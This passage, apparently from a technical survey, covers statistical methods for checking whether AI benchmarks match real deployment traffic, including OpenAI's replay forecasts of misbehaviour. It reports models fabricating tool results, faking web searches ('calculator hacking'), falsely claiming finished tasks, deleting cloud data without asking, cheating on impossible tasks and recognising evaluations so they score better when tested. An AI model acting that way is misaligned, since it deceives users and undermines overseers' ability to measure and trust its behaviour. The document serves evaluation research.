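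### Privacy and outside access

WildChat's users gave explicit consent, while Williams and colleagues relied on users' data settings. They worked with conversations after an automatic process had removed identifying information, and published only aggregate rates and comparisons.

De-identification can interfere with a test. If it replaces names with a placeholder, a classifier can recognise deployment prompts by the placeholder alone, so the evaluator should run the same software on the benchmark. If it removes every link between a user's queries, the evaluator can't correct for clustering by user. Giving each user a random number that doesn't lead back to the account keeps their queries linked.

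Even aggregates can reveal something about individuals. Someone who knows every query in a sample except one might be able to work out the remaining one from an exact MMD value. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise. A procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any single query changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy, since this factor is 2.72 for ε = 1 but only 1.11 for ε = 0.1.

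Kim and Schrab (2023), in *Differentially Private Permutation Tests*, devised a private version of the MMD test. It computes MMD with the true labels and after each shuffle, adds noise of the same scale to all of these values, and finds the p-value in the usual way. The noise doesn't need to grow with the number of shuffles, as it would if each shuffled value were made private separately. Because the true and shuffled values are treated alike, the noise also doesn't cause extra false rejections. *Sharp Minimax Rates for Smooth Two-Sample Testing under Central Differential Privacy* (2026) proves this for categorical data, at any ε and with any number of shuffles.

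The noise reduces the test's power. If the kernel's maximum value is 1 and each side has n prompts, replacing one prompt changes the MMD by at most √2/n, and the noise has a scale of 2√2/(nε). With 1,000 prompts a side, the noise scale is about 0.003 at ε = 1, 0.03 at ε = 0.1 and 0.3 at ε = 0.01. The MMD between the benchmark and the deployment in the five-category example is 0.308, so the test would easily detect the difference at ε = 1 and ε = 0.1 but usually miss it at ε = 0.01.

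Kim and Schrab prove that some loss of power is unavoidable when ε is below a certain threshold. Above the threshold, privacy doesn't change the rate at which the smallest detectable difference shrinks as the sample grows. They also show that the usual MMD² estimate, which leaves out each prompt's comparison with itself, needs more noise than the version that includes those comparisons, so a private test should include them.

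This guarantee protects individual queries rather than users. For a user with ten queries in the sample, the factor is e^(10ε), which is another reason to take only one query per user. The ε values of separate tests on the same log also add up.

With such a test, an outside evaluator could get a result from a company's logs without seeing them. The evaluator would fix the sampling rule, the cut-off and ε in advance, then send the company the benchmark and the code. The company would run the test and return only the noisy result. This protects users but doesn't stop the company from choosing a flattering part of its log. To make that harder, the company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the log before it learns which benchmark the evaluator will use, and an auditor could later check the log against the fingerprint. If the company refuses to cooperate, the evaluator has to use public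 logs such as WildChat.

Williams and colleagues followed part of this procedure within OpenAI. In March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, they publicly registered their predictions, scoring rule and measurement window of seven to 21 days after release. They updated the predictions on April 20 and first looked at the outcomes on April 21. Afterwards they found two errors that had both favoured their method, and published both the original and corrected results. Registration lets readers see such changes, but OpenAI staff still selected the traffic and checked the forecasts.

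### How long a match lasts

A match holds only for the period the queries came from. Seegmiller and Preum provide some evidence of how quickly prompts change with their framework, LENS. They created 192 pairs of training and test settings from 479,000 English conversations that WildChat collected between April 2023 and May 2024. The two settings differed in time in 64 pairs, in user group in 56 and in place in 72. For time, they sorted the conversations by date into 12 equal parts. They defined user groups by when people first appeared and how often they sent prompts, treating each IP address as one user.

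For their fine-tuning experiment, they trained three base models on each of 27 training sets, for a total of 81 models. GPT-4o compared each model's responses to 100 prompts in every setting with those of an "oracle" model, whose training data included the test setting. The models lost 73% of these comparisons on average. This figure is not a drop in accuracy, and it combines very different results. When the training and test settings differed in user group or place, the models lost about 88% of comparisons and won 1% to 2%. When the settings differed only in time, the models lost 44% and won 37%.

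A change of users seems to matter much more than the passing of a few months, though the design probably exaggerates the contrast. In the time settings, the oracle's training data also covered the earlier months, so the two models had learned from similar prompts, whereas in the other settings their training data came from separate groups. The distance between prompts, as measured by MAUVE, doesn't explain the contrast. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike (0.61) than prompts from different periods (0.54), even though the loss rate was twice as high between user groups.

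Within the time settings, prompts tended to shift more and the loss rate tended to rise as the delay grew. Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of representative prompts from different periods and found that the later prompts tended to be longer, with more explicit instructions about format. A fixed benchmark could therefore stop matching real queries even if people kept asking about the same topics.

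Williams and colleagues compared the week-to-week variation in misbehaviour rates within one model's deployment with the change in those rates from one model to the next. For the median type of misbehaviour, the week-to-week variation was larger. Above the 75th percentile, the change between models was larger, so the biggest changes came with new models.

This doesn't prove that users' queries change so much from week to week, because OpenAI also updated system prompts during the deployments, and some of the variation may be chance. The study used about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2's seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week, so a misbehaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 turns would appear in the sample about three times a week.

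Replay gives a better estimate of the effect of the queries alone. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond, in the same test harness, to conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and from its own. The rates on the two sets differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. Differences between the test harness and the one used in deployment caused much larger errors, including one by a factor of 21.

One team sampled from a long window to cover seasonal changes, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts. An evaluator could use the last few complete weeks, which include weekdays and weekends in the right proportion, and add older traffic only when queries vary by season, as they might for a homework helper.

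The margin can help an evaluator decide how often to test. Suppose the margin is three points, an equivalence test has shown that the score gap is at most 1.8 points, and the deployment's score has been moving by up to 0.4 points a month. The gap could exceed the margin after three months, so the evaluator should repeat the test by then. A new model, system prompt, tool or group of users is a reason to repeat it immediately.

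### Repeated tests

Repeating an ordinary test raises the chance of a false alarm. If the benchmark matched the deployment, 12 monthly tests at the 5% level, each on fresh queries, would give at least one false alarm in 46% of years. If an evaluator instead kept adding queries to one sample and retested after each of ten equal batches, the chance of a false alarm would be about 19%. That chance keeps rising with more batches, and an evaluator who never stopped would eventually get a false alarm.

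If the number of tests is fixed, a Bonferroni correction is enough. With twelve tests a year, each test needs a p-value cut-off of 0.0042 and about 75% more queries to keep the same power.

Testing by betting lets the evaluator check as often as they like. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2021) describes an imaginary gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis. Every bet must be fair if the null hypothesis is true, so that the gambler's wealth stays at 1 on average. The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis if the wealth ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. With fair bets and no borrowing, the chance of ever turning 1 into 20 is at most one in 20, since otherwise the average wealth would exceed 1. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, holds however often the evaluator checks.

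Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, turn the classifier test into a series of bets. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Flip a fair coin to choose between the benchmark and the deployment, and draw a prompt from that source.
2. Let the classifier guess the source, and stake a fraction λ of the wealth on its guess.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ if the guess is right and by 1 − λ if it is wrong.
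4. If the wealth is at least 20, reject the null hypothesis and stop. Otherwise, add the prompt to the classifier's training data, update λ and return to step 1.

The method uses each prompt first for testing and then for training, so the evaluator doesn't have to split the sample. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried a version that bets more on confident guesses on 802 photographs of faces with different expressions. Given enough photographs, this version always detected the difference between two groups of expressions, and it needed fewer photographs than a betting test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

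In the five-category example, the best classifier is right 62.5% of the time. With λ = 0.25, the wealth typically grows by about 3.2% per prompt and reaches 20 after about 95 prompts. If the null hypothesis were true, the classifier would be right half the time and the wealth would typically shrink by about 3% per prompt.

Adjusting the stake to the classifier's confidence makes the test faster. Ramdas (2026), in *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting*, proves that the logarithm of the wealth can't grow faster in the long run than twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence per pair of prompts, one from each source. The paper also gives procedures that reach this rate even when the distributions aren't known in advance. In the example, the limit is 0.107 per pair, so an ideal gambler would reach a wealth of 20 after about 28 pairs. A real gambler would need more pairs because they have to learn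 how the two sources differ.

A benchmark of 500 prompts would run out after 500 pairs. But if the evaluator treats the benchmark as a fixed list, its category shares are known, so the gambler can bet on deployment queries alone. Before each query, the gambler uses the earlier ones to forecast the probability of each category. The query then multiplies the gambler's wealth by the forecast probability of its category, divided by that category's share of the benchmark. For example, if the gambler forecasts a 20% chance that the next query asks for advice, and advice makes up 8% of the benchmark, a query asking for advice multiplies the wealth by 0.20 / 0.08 = 2.5. The ideal growth rate is now the Kullback–Leibler divergence, 0.217 per query in the example, and at that rate the wealth would reach 20 after about 14 queries.

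These bets are fair only if, when the null hypothesis is true, earlier queries don't help predict the next one. Several messages in a row from one user would break this condition, because a gambler who has just seen a coding question can expect another. Again, the simplest solution is to use one query per user.

A betting test on pairs stays valid even when both distributions change over time, as long as they remain equal. Shekhar and Ramdas point out that permutation tests can't be used then. The betting test is therefore useful for comparing two live deployments, but this advantage doesn't carry over to a fixed benchmark, which stays the same while users' queries change.

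An ordinary test is usually better for a single test with a sample size chosen in advance. Ramdas shows that the betting threshold has almost no power against differences that an ordinary test can only just detect. The gambler may also lose nearly everything during a long period when the prompts match the traffic, and then react slowly when the traffic changes. Ramdas's procedure sets aside half of the initial wealth and reserves some of the rest for gamblers who start later, so the total never falls below 0.5.

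Because no benchmark matches a deployment exactly, a good betting test of exact equality will sooner or later reject. To detect only a drop that matters, the evaluator can bet against the hypothesis that the deployment's pass rate is still within three points of the benchmark's 78.2%, and so at least 75.2%. After each query, the evaluator multiplies the wealth by

1 + 0.2 × (0.752 − y)

where y is 1 if the model passes and 0 if it fails. A failure raises the wealth by about 15% and a pass lowers it by about 5%. These changes balance on average when the pass rate is 75.2%, and the gambler loses on average when it is higher, so the chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%. If the pass rate had fallen to 71.2%, the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 725 queries.

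## What can be done when a benchmark does not match?

If the model responds differently in the benchmark's harness than in deployment, the evaluator should fix the harness first. If the prompts differ from deployment queries, the evaluator can reweight the existing scores, add the missing kinds of prompts, or replay real conversations instead of using the benchmark. Reweighting takes the least work. Replay comes closest to the deployment but requires access to its logs.

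### Reweighting the scores

Reweighting changes how much each benchmark prompt counts towards the average. The weight of a prompt is its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the benchmark:

w(x) = p_D(x) / p_B(x)

*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits this method, called importance weighting, to a paper by Shimodaira from 2000. If f(x) is the model's expected score on prompt x, then

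E_D[f] = Σ p_D(x) f(x) = Σ p_B(x) w(x) f(x)

so the weighted average over the benchmark equals the plain average over the deployment.

Nobody knows the probability of an individual prompt, so evaluators usually weight by category. In the five-category example, the weights are 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375 for coding, 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5 for writing, 1 for factual questions, 0.23 / 0.08 = 2.875 for advice and 1 for harmful requests. The weighted average is 0.40 × 0.375 × 90 + 0.20 × 1.5 × 80 + 0.30 × 1 × 70 + 0.08 × 2.875 × 50 + 0.02 × 1 × 60 = 71.2%, which equals the deployment average.

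Unequal weights make the score less precise. For a benchmark of 500 prompts, the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw² = 500² / 743.75, or about 336, and the standard error rises from 1.8 points to 2.5. More than half the variance comes from the 40 advice prompts. Adding 100 more advice prompts and recalculating the weights would lower the standard error to about 2.0 points.

The evaluator also has to estimate the deployment's category shares. An estimate from 1,000 real queries has a standard error of only about 0.4 points and doesn't require grading the responses. If grading is feasible, however, about 336 graded real queries would give the same precision as the reweighted benchmark without its assumptions.

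According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), importance weighting can give the right answer under two assumptions: that the source data cover everything in the target, and that the outcome depends on the input in the same way in both.

If the benchmark had no advice prompts, the weight for advice would be 0.23 / 0, which is undefined, and reweighting the other four categories could not make up for the gap. Weighting those four by their deployment shares gives 77.5%, which is 6.3 points too high. Without an assumption about advice, the evaluator can say only that the deployment average is between 59.7% (if the model fails every advice request) and 82.7% (if it passes them all). Collecting and grading 100 real advice requests would estimate the missing pass rate with a standard error of five points, or 1.15 points in the overall average.

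Reweighting by category also fails if the benchmark's prompts within a category differ from the deployment's. If the model passed only 70% of the deployment's coding questions because they were harder than the benchmark's, the true average would be 68.2%, but the reweighted score would still be 71.2%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a similar example, where weighting by user attributes corrects for a change in the mix of users but not for a change in what similar users do.

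Weighting on more features reduces this problem but makes the estimate less precise. Kim and colleagues found that 88% of real coding requests gave little more than the problem itself, compared with 7% of benchmark problems. Correcting for this difference alone would give each problem in that 7% a weight of 12.6 and reduce the effective sample size of 500 benchmark problems to about 45.

An evaluator can also get weights from a classifier trained to distinguish deployment prompts from benchmark prompts, using equal numbers of each. If c(x) is the classifier's probability that prompt x came from the deployment, the weight is c(x) / (1 − c(x)). When the two sets barely overlap, nearly all benchmark prompts get weights close to zero and a few get very large ones. *OTROPE* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models from existing data, reports a simulation in which methods that rely on this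 ratio performed poorly when overlap was weak.

Capping the weights makes the score more stable but can be misleading. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) studies a method that chooses weights to minimize the MMD between two samples, with no weight above a cap. When overlap was poor, the cap raised the effective sample size, but only by ruling out the large weights needed for a full correction.

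*Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) found the same in simulated medical trials. As overlap weakened, one weighting method kept an effective sample size of 644 while another's fell to 134, but the first method's errors were 25% to 47% larger.

A high effective sample size therefore doesn't prove that reweighting has worked. A better check is whether the reweighted benchmark matches the deployment on a feature that wasn't used to compute the weights. If the evaluator weighted by category, for example, the weighted average prompt length should also match the deployment's. Grading the model's answers to a small sample of real queries is a more direct check. If the reweighted score is still wrong, the cause could be a response shift, missing prompts or badly estimated weights.

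### Weights and model rankings

Changing the weights can change which model comes first. In 2024, Siska and colleagues tried 100,000 sets of random weights on each of four benchmarks. The top two models swapped places in about half of the weightings on ANLI, a test of judging whether one statement follows from another, but almost never on CNN/Daily Mail, a test of summarising news stories.

Those weights didn't depend on what the prompts were about, so they don't represent any particular deployment. Random weights like these move an average about as much as drawing a new sample of prompts would. The standard deviation of the reweighted average is √(s̄(1 − s̄)/(n + 1)), which is almost exactly Miller's standard error. For the 1,200 prompts in ANLI and an accuracy of 60%, it is 1.4 points. The reversals on ANLI therefore show mainly that the top two models were too close to tell apart with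 1,200 prompts.

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) separates the effect of content from this noise. It selects the items that least favour one family of models over another of equal ability and compares the resulting rankings with those from matched random subsets. On four of five benchmarks, nearly tied models swapped places more often with the selected items than with the random subsets, although the overall rankings were stable.

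The choice of prompts matters most to someone choosing between two similar models. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that rankings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, differ substantially between categories of prompt. The paper also describes a tool that lets people set their own weight for each category. A developer can make such reweighting possible for any benchmark by publishing the score and the number of prompts for each category.

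### When the evaluator needs new evidence

Weighting the results cannot show how a model handles a kind of prompt that the benchmark lacks. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) gives a general condition for when a benchmark supports a decision. Let E be the evidence that the benchmark records about a candidate, and D the right decision. The evidence is sufficient only if D = φ(E) for some function φ, which means that the same decision is right for any two candidates with the same evidence.

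Suppose two models give identical answers to every benchmark prompt, but only one gives safe medical advice, which the benchmark doesn't cover. Any statistic calculated from the benchmark results, such as an average, a confidence interval or a reweighted score, will be the same for both models, so it can't justify deploying one and not the other.

Mansouri and Arai tested their approach on toxicology, materials and image data, not on language models. In the toxicology data, seven laboratory tests served as the benchmark, and the decision depended on the result of another test. Deciding from the seven alone was wrong for 1.19% of compounds. A procedure that ran the other test whenever the evidence was unclear reduced this to 0.027%. However, it decided only 0.66% of compounds without running the other test, so the improvement came almost entirely from measuring that result directly. The equivalent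 for a chatbot is collecting the model's responses to real queries.

### OpenAI's replay procedure

An evaluator with access to logs can do this before a new model is released, by replaying conversations that users had with an earlier model. The procedure that Williams and colleagues used at OpenAI to forecast misbehaviour has five steps:

1. Draw user turns uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model, and cut each conversation off after that turn.
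2. Have the new model generate the next response, in a harness as close as possible to the deployment's.
3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a list of categories and the instructions for grading each one. The forecast is the share of responses that the grader flags.
5. After release, grade real traffic in the same way and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million eligible ChatGPT conversations to make and check forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts covered 20 categories, eleven of which were types of harmful content, such as hate and encouragement of self-harm. Most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

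The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the final forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes.

An OpenAI model did the grading for both the forecasts and the real traffic. A forecast therefore predicts what the grader will flag. If the grader always overlooks some form of misbehaviour, the forecast can look accurate while the forecast and measured rates are both too low.

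### Accuracy of the forecasts

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, though some errors were far larger. Across the 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Reusing an earlier model's rates can do almost as well on this measure, because misbehaviour that is common in one model tends to be common in the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

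Replay was better than OpenAI's Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Challenging Prompts are real prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on nine categories of harmful content over three releases, for a total of 27 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 20 cases, and the selected prompts did so in 16. In the 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was correct in 12 and the selected prompts in seven.

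Replay's advantage, 12 correct predictions to seven, may be smaller than it looks. Only four of the 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 forecast, and the rest are retrospective. Three of the six misses for the selected prompts concern extremism, where those prompts drew no violations from any model, so the predicted change was zero. Without extremism, replay was right in nine of ten cases and the selected prompts in seven of ten.

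The researchers had registered two hypotheses about the rates themselves: that replay would be more accurate than the previous model's rates, and that it would be more accurate than rates estimated from the selected prompts. They scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the actual number of violations. The table gives the p-values at three stages.

| Version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against the selected prompts |
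|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections made after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Replay was never significantly more accurate than the previous model's rates. On average, the April forecasts were more accurate than those rates, but the March and final forecasts were slightly less accurate, though the final ones were better in 11 of the 20 categories. The final forecasts were also better than the selected prompts in six of nine categories, but Williams and colleagues say this result isn't confirmatory because they corrected the data after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones made before release, were not significantly better than either baseline.

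One correction fixed a programming error that had made the estimates from the selected prompts less accurate. The other fixed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which the researchers had entered as 74 per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7. The actual rate for GPT-5.4 was 322.3, so the mistake had made GPT-5.2's rates look like a much worse forecast of GPT-5.4's than they were.

The selected prompts were also a weak baseline for predicting rates. To convert results on these prompts into rates, the researchers fitted a separate line for each category, using data from only three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted 0.7 violations per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 11.4.

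Williams and colleagues partly attribute the null result to many rates hardly changing between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Replay was closer to the GPT-5.4 rates than the previous rates were in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. However, a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories chosen because they changed, and a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change. On the other hand, the scoring gives most weight to common misbehaviour, and replay would have come out ahead on average if the fabricated facts category had been excluded.

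The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The previous model's rate, 11.0, would have been a much better forecast. Replay was more useful for discovering the behaviour, which appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later established that the automated audit would have found it before that model's release.

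OpenAI is assessing its own method. Its staff built the harness, wrote the grading instructions, selected the traffic and measured the outcomes, and nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison without the logs. The published null result and corrections make the study more credible but do not replace an independent test.

### Harness error and prompt error

A forecast for GPT-5.4 can be wrong because people asked GPT-5.2 different things, or because the test harness differs from the deployed one. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, once they had them. This splits the error into two factors:

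forecast / actual rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / actual rate)

GPT-5.4 generated the responses for every rate here, and the three rates on conversations come from replay. The first factor therefore reflects only the source of the prompts. The second factor reflects the harness, because it compares replay with the real deployment on the same source of conversations. The two factors can offset each other, for example if one doubles the forecast and the other halves it.

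The source of the prompts changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the harness must account for a factor of at least eight in the error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the harness error came mainly from generating responses with different software than the one that serves users. They have since fixed this problem.

The results of tool calls are harder to reproduce, because a web search or a command depends on things outside the conversation that may have changed. Calculator hacking involves the browser, so it is plausible that it was especially sensitive to such differences.

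The prompts may have a larger effect for other releases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out about three months apart and served similar users through the same product. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that replay would still work after a sudden change in a model's capabilities, which could bring very different queries.

Harness error matters less when the evaluator compares two models in the same harness. If the harness halves every rate, the ratio between the models stays the same. For example, replay gave harassment rates of 37.6 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, when the actual rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Both replayed rates were much too low, but an evaluator comparing them would have correctly concluded that little had changed. Comparing GPT-5.4's replayed rate with GPT-5.2's actual rate would have led the evaluator to conclude that harassment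 had fallen by about a third.

OpenAI used replay before releasing its next model. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the procedure "still experimental" and reports that replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic sometimes gave significantly biased rates. It also suggests that removing personal information from the conversations may have led the grader to wrongly flag statements as fabricated. An evaluator can detect such problems by replaying the current model on its own traffic before trusting any forecast for a new one.

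### Replay for agents

Replay is hardest for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

The imitation was poor at first. A judge model shown a real continuation and a replayed one mistook the replayed one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. This shows only that one judge model couldn't tell the difference, and the researchers had tuned the imitation against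 that judge.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) used the method to compare two models on 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 73. If the tasks are independent, chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. The judge mistook Astra's replayed session for the real one 42.6% of the time, so the replay was somewhat less convincing than in the earlier study. OpenAI cautions that internal coding work differs from what customers do, so the rates don't directly measure the safety of the public deployment.

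A simulation can be useful even if the rates it produces are inaccurate. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in simulated conversations before they reach customers. Running 100 conversations takes under ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank still uses results with real customers to decide whether to deploy an agent.

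### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can't replay private logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could be used instead. They replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in deployment. The WildChat estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

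Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. The predicted rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of those in the sample had at most two user messages. In 3%, the only message was a greeting.

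The predictions were much worse for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tool results. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. But they also report an average error of only 3.6-fold across the eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The two figures can't both be ordinary averages of the same errors, so it isn't clear how large the difference is. Errors in the six categories were also significantly larger on a second measure, which allows for chance in rare events.

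Outside researchers face two further difficulties. They usually can't see the model's private reasoning, which helps a grader decide whether the model was being deceptive. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but made predictions of concealed uncertainty about three times worse. Outside researchers would also have to use a public interface, whereas Sheahan and Carroll generated the WildChat responses with OpenAI's own safety systems in place. Differences in the harness caused the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts, so outsiders' errors could well be larger.

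WildChat does allow comparisons between companies' models, even though the companies can't see one another's logs. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of its conversations with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the responses. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios. For those 11, the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Newer models did better on both, which could explain much of the agreement even if neither ranking is a good guide to real deployments.

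The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, and they compare this to "marking its own homework". The ranking hardly changed with a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model. The conversations are public, so outside researchers could run a better test by repeating the comparison with judges from other companies.

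## Can the model tell a benchmark from real use?

Another advantage of replay over a benchmark is that the model is less likely to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". A model that recognises tests is in effect classifying prompts as benchmark or deployment. It processes the whole prompt, so it may pick up cues that the evaluator's embedding discards.

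These cues affect the score only if the model acts on them. Let A be the set of prompts that the model takes for tests, and suppose that taking a prompt for a test raises the pass rate by g points. If the two settings are otherwise alike, the benchmark score exceeds the deployment score by

g × [P_B(A) − P_D(A)]

Suppose a model classifies 99% of benchmark prompts and 5% of real prompts as tests. If it passes 80% of the prompts it classifies as tests and 70% of the rest, it scores 79.9% on the benchmark and 70.5% in deployment. This gap could exist even if the two sets of prompts matched in category, length and embedding, so reweighting on those features would not close it.

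Writing style is one possible cue. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026), models read paragraphs in the style of either AI researchers or ordinary users and said whether they were in an evaluation. The researchers' style raised the rate of "evaluation" answers by 13 to 27 percentage points. Even when the system prompt described a real deployment, the models answered "evaluation" 15% to 55% of the time, so an evaluator can't rely on a system prompt to hide a test.

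### GPT-5.2's ability to recognise tests

Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 can tell evaluations from real use. They showed full records of the model's work on six groups of tests to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each record came from real use or an evaluation. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the test records as evaluations, depending on the group, compared with 5.38% of records from real use.

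For any classifier, the difference between these rates is a lower bound on the total variation distance. The group with the lowest rate has a difference of 0.989 − 0.054 = 0.935, so every group is at least 0.93 from production. That group had only 360 records, but allowing for sampling error lowers the bound to about 0.92. At that distance, benchmark and deployment scores could differ by almost any amount under the general bound on scores.

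The actual gap could still be small. The copy's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions, and these may not affect how well the model does.

The rate for replayed conversations was 5.12%, 0.26 points from the production rate. With more than 200,000 records in each set, that difference is about four standard errors if the records are independent, so an ordinary significance test would reject a perfect match. But a difference this small hardly matters. The comparison also favored replay, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from its own deployment and only the final response in each record was new.

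### Realism win rate

Researchers can also measure how recognisable a test is by comparing transcripts in pairs. A judge, usually a language model, reads one transcript from a test and one from real use, and picks the one that seems more real. The realism win rate, w, is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript.

A low win rate also sets a lower limit on the total variation distance. Call the distance t. Each distribution is then a mixture, with weight 1 − t on a part that both share and weight t on a part of its own. If the evaluator draws the two transcripts independently, both come from the shared part with probability (1 − t)². In those pairs nothing distinguishes the test from the real transcript, so if the order is random, the test wins exactly half of them whatever the judge does. The win rate is therefore at least half of (1 − t)², and rearranging gives

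t ≥ 1 − √(2w)

A win rate of 5% in paired comparisons implies a distance of at least 1 − √0.10 = 0.68. A classifier with 95% balanced accuracy on single transcripts would imply at least 0.90. The lower bound from pairs is smaller because a judge can succeed when only one of the two transcripts is identifiable.

At a win rate of 50%, the limit is zero. As with a classifier at 50% accuracy, this doesn't prove a match.

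### Measured win rates

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) applied this measure to Petri, in which a model called the auditor runs the test. The scenarios tempted a coding agent to cheat on an impossible task. The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The study used 50 test transcripts but only 25 real ones, all from the first author's coding sessions, so the results compare the tests with only one person's use.

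Realistic surroundings didn't help much when the situation itself was unusual. In a scenario where the model learned it would be shut down, adding the same resources left the win rate near 0%. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the resources to the rewrite raised it to 19.3%. According to *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, realistic prompts weren't enough either, because a prompt generator made the first user message more realistic but not the transcript as a whole.

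Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had each tested model judge its own tests against real use. Sonnet 4.6 judged the standard Petri test more realistic in 10% of pairs, Opus 4.8 in only 2% and GPT-5.5 in 1%. Using more computation to revise the auditor's actions raised all three rates. But a copy of the tested model also guided the revisions, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge.

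The revised tests also drifted from their original purpose. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the auditor followed its instructions less closely as realism increased, though the gains in win rate persisted among the tests that stayed on topic. A developer who makes a test more realistic could therefore end up measuring something other than what they intended.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took real coding sessions from SWE-chat, cut each one off partway through, and had an auditor continue it. The resulting transcripts won 42% of comparisons with other real sessions. The original sessions won 43%, and tests that an auditor had invented from scratch won 29%.

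The 95% confidence interval for the difference between continued and original sessions runs from −4.0 to 1.5 points, so the two win rates match to within five points. But the comparison includes only ten original sessions. The judge also read the real beginning along with the continuation, which lasted at most three exchanges, so a slightly artificial ending could go unnoticed after a long real beginning.

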